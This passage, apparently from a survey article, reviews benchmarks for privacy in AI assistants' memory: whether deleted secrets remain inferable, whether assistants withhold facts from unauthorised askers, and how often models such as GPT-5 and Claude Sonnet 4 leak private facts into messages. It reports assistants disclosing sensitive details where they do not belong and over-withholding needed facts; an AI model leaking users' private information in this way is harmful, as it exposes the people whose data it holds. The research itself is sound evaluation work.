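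In a second experiment, the code's three parts remained in separate memory records, along with a public rule for joining them. A search of the memory for the complete code would have found nothing, but three small models rebuilt it exactly in 62% to 99% of cases. When the researchers removed one part, no model produced the full code, but they still revealed the other two parts in most cases.

Deleting or rebuilding every summary that drew on the original message stopped the recovery. This worked because the software had a complete record of where each summary came from, which a real product may lack.

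The scoring program also gave false assurance, reporting no recoveries for two of the models even though the code appeared in 77 and 78 of 104 raw replies. The prompt had asked for the answer in one format, and the program looked for another. Testers should search the raw replies as well.

### Secrets that the remaining messages imply

When a message is deleted, Zhang and colleagues' software also deletes every record derived from it, which rules out leftover copies. They then test whether the remaining messages still give the secret away. Their benchmark has 456 invented secrets in 15 long conversations, averaging almost 2,900 messages each. In one conversation, a user asks the assistant to forget that the company hired a firm owned by its finance chief's wife. Other messages still mention the contract, the firm's owner, her husband and his job, and together they reveal the secret even though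 none does alone.

Each secret has about eight such messages, which form about 16 different combinations that are each enough to infer it. Let D be the messages that state the secret and X the messages that the assistant deletes. Deletion succeeds if

D ⊆ X, and X ∩ S ≠ ∅ for every sufficient combination S

The assistant has to delete every direct statement and at least one message from each combination. On average, three well-chosen deletions beyond the direct statements are enough.

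The researchers measured what remained in two ways. Native recovery is the share of secrets the model gets right when the assistant's own search supplies the memories. Residual recovery is the share the same model gets right when it receives all the surviving records that came from the relevant messages. The questions are multiple-choice, and the model may decline to answer. A control model recovered 96% to 99% of the secrets with the relevant messages and none without them.

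The table gives the results in percent with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the model. In the cleanup, the model deleted ten more messages, chosen from 20 that the search had found.

| Memory design | Statement deleted: native | Statement deleted: residual | After cleanup: native | After cleanup: residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages, word for word | 59.9 | 98.2 | 10.3 | 44.3 |
| Whole sessions, word for word | 24.3 | 98.7 | 9.9 | 56.8 |
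| MemoryBank | 40.1 | 93.0 | 15.8 | 71.7 |
| Nemori | 59.4 | 85.1 | 30.0 | 52.4 |
| LightMem | 66.0 | 88.8 | 23.0 | 41.9 |

A tester who only questioned the assistant after deleting the statement would have rated the whole-session design safest, although its memory still supported almost every secret. After the cleanup, the first design answered only 10.3% of the questions, but at least 38% of the secrets it could no longer answer questions about were still recoverable from its memory.

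A positive control run before the deletion would not have revealed this problem. In the first design, ordinary questions found 95% of the recoverable secrets before the deletion but less than a quarter afterward. The same search engine picks the candidates for deletion and later retrieves the memories for the test, so messages it ranks low tend to survive the deletion and then go undetected in the test.

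The search was also the main obstacle to deleting more, because the 20 candidates contained only about half of the relevant messages. Deleting all 20 still left 43% to 51% of secrets recoverable in two of the three designs tested this way, and more in MemoryBank. Letting the model choose its ten deletions from 60 candidates instead of 20 lowered the share of secrets still recoverable by 12 to 24 percentage points. But in the three published designs, about six of every ten extra deletions removed messages unrelated to the secret.

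Zhang and colleagues wrote every conversation so that the secret could be inferred, so the table doesn't estimate how often real deletions fail. An assistant that had never received the direct statement would also have recovered nearly all the secrets. Deleting only the direct statement was therefore a complete success by the standard of matching a reference model. *MemCut* tests the stronger claim that nobody can work out the secret from the memory. The user in the example probably wants that, but she may also need the assistant to remember the contract.

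### Withholding a fact or failing to find it

Assistants also have to withhold some memories from some people. In *MEMARENA*, Zhang and Ma (2026) simulated 50 people talking to one another and to their assistants for 15 days. Other people then asked an assistant about its owner's protected facts, such as one meant only for friends. The correct response was to decline 73 of these requests and answer 71. The assistant had the asker's identity and closeness to the owner, but no explicit rule for each fact.

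Let P be the share of forbidden requests for which the assistant withholds the fact, and U the share of permitted requests that it answers correctly. The score is

F1 = 2PU / (P + U)

An assistant that refuses everyone has U = 0 and one that tells everyone has P = 0, so both score zero.

Zhang and Ma tested five small open models with four practical ways of supplying memories. These assistants disclosed the fact in at most 19% of forbidden requests, but with one exception they also answered at most 3% of permitted requests, and none scored above 19 out of 100. When given the right conversations directly, the models disclosed the fact in 75% to 99% of forbidden requests.

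The assistants had mostly withheld facts because they couldn't find them. Across all the tests, including those that supplied the right conversations, only 0.7% of the responses that kept a fact from a forbidden person refused on grounds of permission. Most of the rest were some version of "I don't know". The researchers could check rankings for an ordinary keyword search, where the relevant conversation fell outside the top ten results for 56 of the 73 forbidden requests (76.7%) and had a median rank of 77th out of about 409.

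These figures suggest that improving the assistant's search would make it much less private, even if the part that decides what to disclose stayed the same. Keyword search put the right conversation in the top ten 23% of the time, and one of the models, Qwen3-8B, disclosed 94% of the facts when it had the right conversation. If permission made no difference to the model, it should leak about 0.23 × 0.94, or 22%, of the facts. The measured rate was 18.7%. By the same calculation, the model would leak about 75% of the facts with a search that succeeded 80% of the time.

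Labeling each request in the prompt as allowed or denied barely helped, and the models still disclosed 71% to 99% of the forbidden facts. Written rules in the system prompt worked much better in the hospital-record experiments by Sun and colleagues, so a bare label may be too weak an instruction. Neither result shows how the largest models would behave.

### The same question from two people

The way to separate good judgement from a bad search is to have a forbidden and a permitted person ask the same question about the same fact. Let r be the chance that the search finds the fact, and let d_F and d_P be the chances that the model then tells the forbidden and the permitted person. If the search works the same way for both, then

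leak rate ÷ rate of useful answers = (r × d_F) ÷ (r × d_P) = d_F ÷ d_P

Comparing how often an assistant reveals information to permitted and forbidden people controls for the quality of its search. Two assistants that each tell 5% of forbidden people have the same leak rate, but if one tells 50% of permitted people and the other tells 5%, only the first is taking permission into account.

*MEMARENA* includes requests that the assistant may answer, but they don't seem to match the forbidden ones exactly. Qwen3-8B with keyword search disclosed facts to forbidden people more often than to permitted ones, which is hard to explain unless the two sets of requests asked about different mixes of facts. Some other search methods raised the combined score to between 41 and 54, but almost entirely by finding one friends-only fact, which the models then told to friends and others alike. Because the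 score depends on so few distinct facts, it can rise sharply without any improvement in judgement.

*GateMem* (2026) tests assistants shared by a whole hospital, office, school or household, and is stricter with those that fail to recall information. On a forbidden request, the assistant must refuse or leave out the protected details, and "I have no memory of that" counts as a failure. This prevents an assistant from passing just because its search missed the information. But it also penalises a system that deliberately gives the same reply whether a fact is forbidden or doesn't exist, even though that reply reveals less to the person asking. After a deletion, the assistant passes only if it says it has no such memory.

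The overall score multiplies the share of legitimate requests answered properly by the shares of access and deletion tests passed. An assistant that gets 90% on each therefore scores only 73% overall. *GateMem* reports that no method did well on all three. Its deletion test covers only what the assistant's replies reveal.

### Contextual integrity

Many researchers decide which requests to forbid by using contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) describes its parts: the type of information, the person it concerns, the sender, the recipient, and the terms on which the information passes between them. Sharing violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting where the person first disclosed the information. For example, a doctor can properly send a patient's diagnosis to a specialist for treatment, but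 not to the patient's employer.

A tester can vary one of these parts and hold the others fixed. In an example from *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* (2026), a coworker knows that Jordan has a chronic illness and has Jordan's permission to share this. Only the person asking changes, and may be a specialist, a relative, an employer, a stranger or a journalist. This extends the paired test from two people to five.

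In *CIMemories*, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) applied the theory to assistants that write messages for their users. They invented ten people with about 147 remembered facts each, and gave the assistant about 46 tasks per person, such as applying for a loan or negotiating a lease. All of a person's memories were in the prompt, so the assistant could not avoid a leak just because a search had failed to find the fact. On average, a task required sharing about seven of the facts, while about 84 others were inappropriate to share.

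Each model attempted every task five times. The table shows the share of facts that the model revealed at least once where they did not belong, and the average share of necessary facts that it included.

| Model | Facts leaked at least once | Necessary facts included |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| o3 | 38.5% | 55.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% |
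| Qwen3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

GPT-4o leaked the least but also left out more necessary facts than any other model. GPT-5 had the best combined result on the two measures, though asking it to be more careful made it leave out more necessary facts as well as leak less. In one published example of a leak, a message to a landlord about a lease mentions that the user's nursing licence is suspended. The tested models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

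The leak figures reflect heavy use. GPT-5 had leaked 0.1% of the facts after one task and 9.6%, or roughly 14 facts about each person, after 40 tasks with one attempt each. With five attempts at each task, it leaked 25.1%, because it leaked different facts when given the same prompt again.

The true leak rates may be higher, because the automated judge counted a fact only if the message stated it in full. A hint that the user was in trouble with the nursing board would not count. In a similar test of office assistants, *CI-Work* (2026) compared another automated judge with the majority view of three people. They disagreed in 43 cases, and in 38 of those the judge missed the assistant's use of sensitive information that the majority had identified.

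A passing result also applies only to the version of the assistant tested. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) used the *CIMemories* tasks to show that fine-tuning a model to be more helpful can make it worse at keeping irrelevant private facts out of its messages.

### Disagreement about what to withhold

Measuring a leak rate requires agreement on what the assistant should have withheld. People in the *CI-Work* study agreed 84% to 86% of the time on whether an assistant had used a piece of information. Whether it should have used the information is harder to settle. *Say Something Else* (2026) notes that people often disagree about what violates privacy because their experiences and preferences differ, and *Personalized Privacy Control in LLMs via Attention Head Intervention* (2026) makes the same point about users in identical situations. One person applying for leave would want the assistant to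 mention their depression because it supports the request, while another would never want an employer to know.

Mireshghallah and colleagues had GPT-5 label each combination of fact and task while playing three characters: one very protective of privacy, one pragmatic and one unconcerned. To avoid disputed cases, they kept a label only when every run of all three characters agreed, which left about 56 of the 147 facts in a typical task (38%) unlabeled. The reported scores therefore cover only the clearer cases, and an assistant could score perfectly while handling the unlabeled facts in ways that many users would hate.

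The three characters were also all the same model, GPT-5, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three people. GPT-5 was also one of the models under test, which may have biased the results in its favour. The paper cites earlier findings that language models usually agree with people about what is private or are more cautious. If GPT-5 was too cautious, some of the recorded leaks were facts most people would have been happy to share.

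*Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) did not use *CIMemories* for its main experiments, partly because much of the released data had empty labels. Some of these are presumably the disputed cases. Filling them in by majority vote would make the dataset easier to use, but would treat the minority's preferences as mistakes.

Asking more people doesn't fully solve the problem. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) points out that laws do not always match people's moral norms, and that surveys of individual preferences can miss interests that a group shares. For example, a user may be willing to tell an insurer about an inherited disease, but doing so also reveals that her brother may have it too.

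A tester can ask a personal assistant's owner in advance who may know what, then check whether the assistant follows those instructions. This gives each request a definite answer without assuming that everyone wants the same one. This method still leaves out the brother, who never gave the assistant any instructions.
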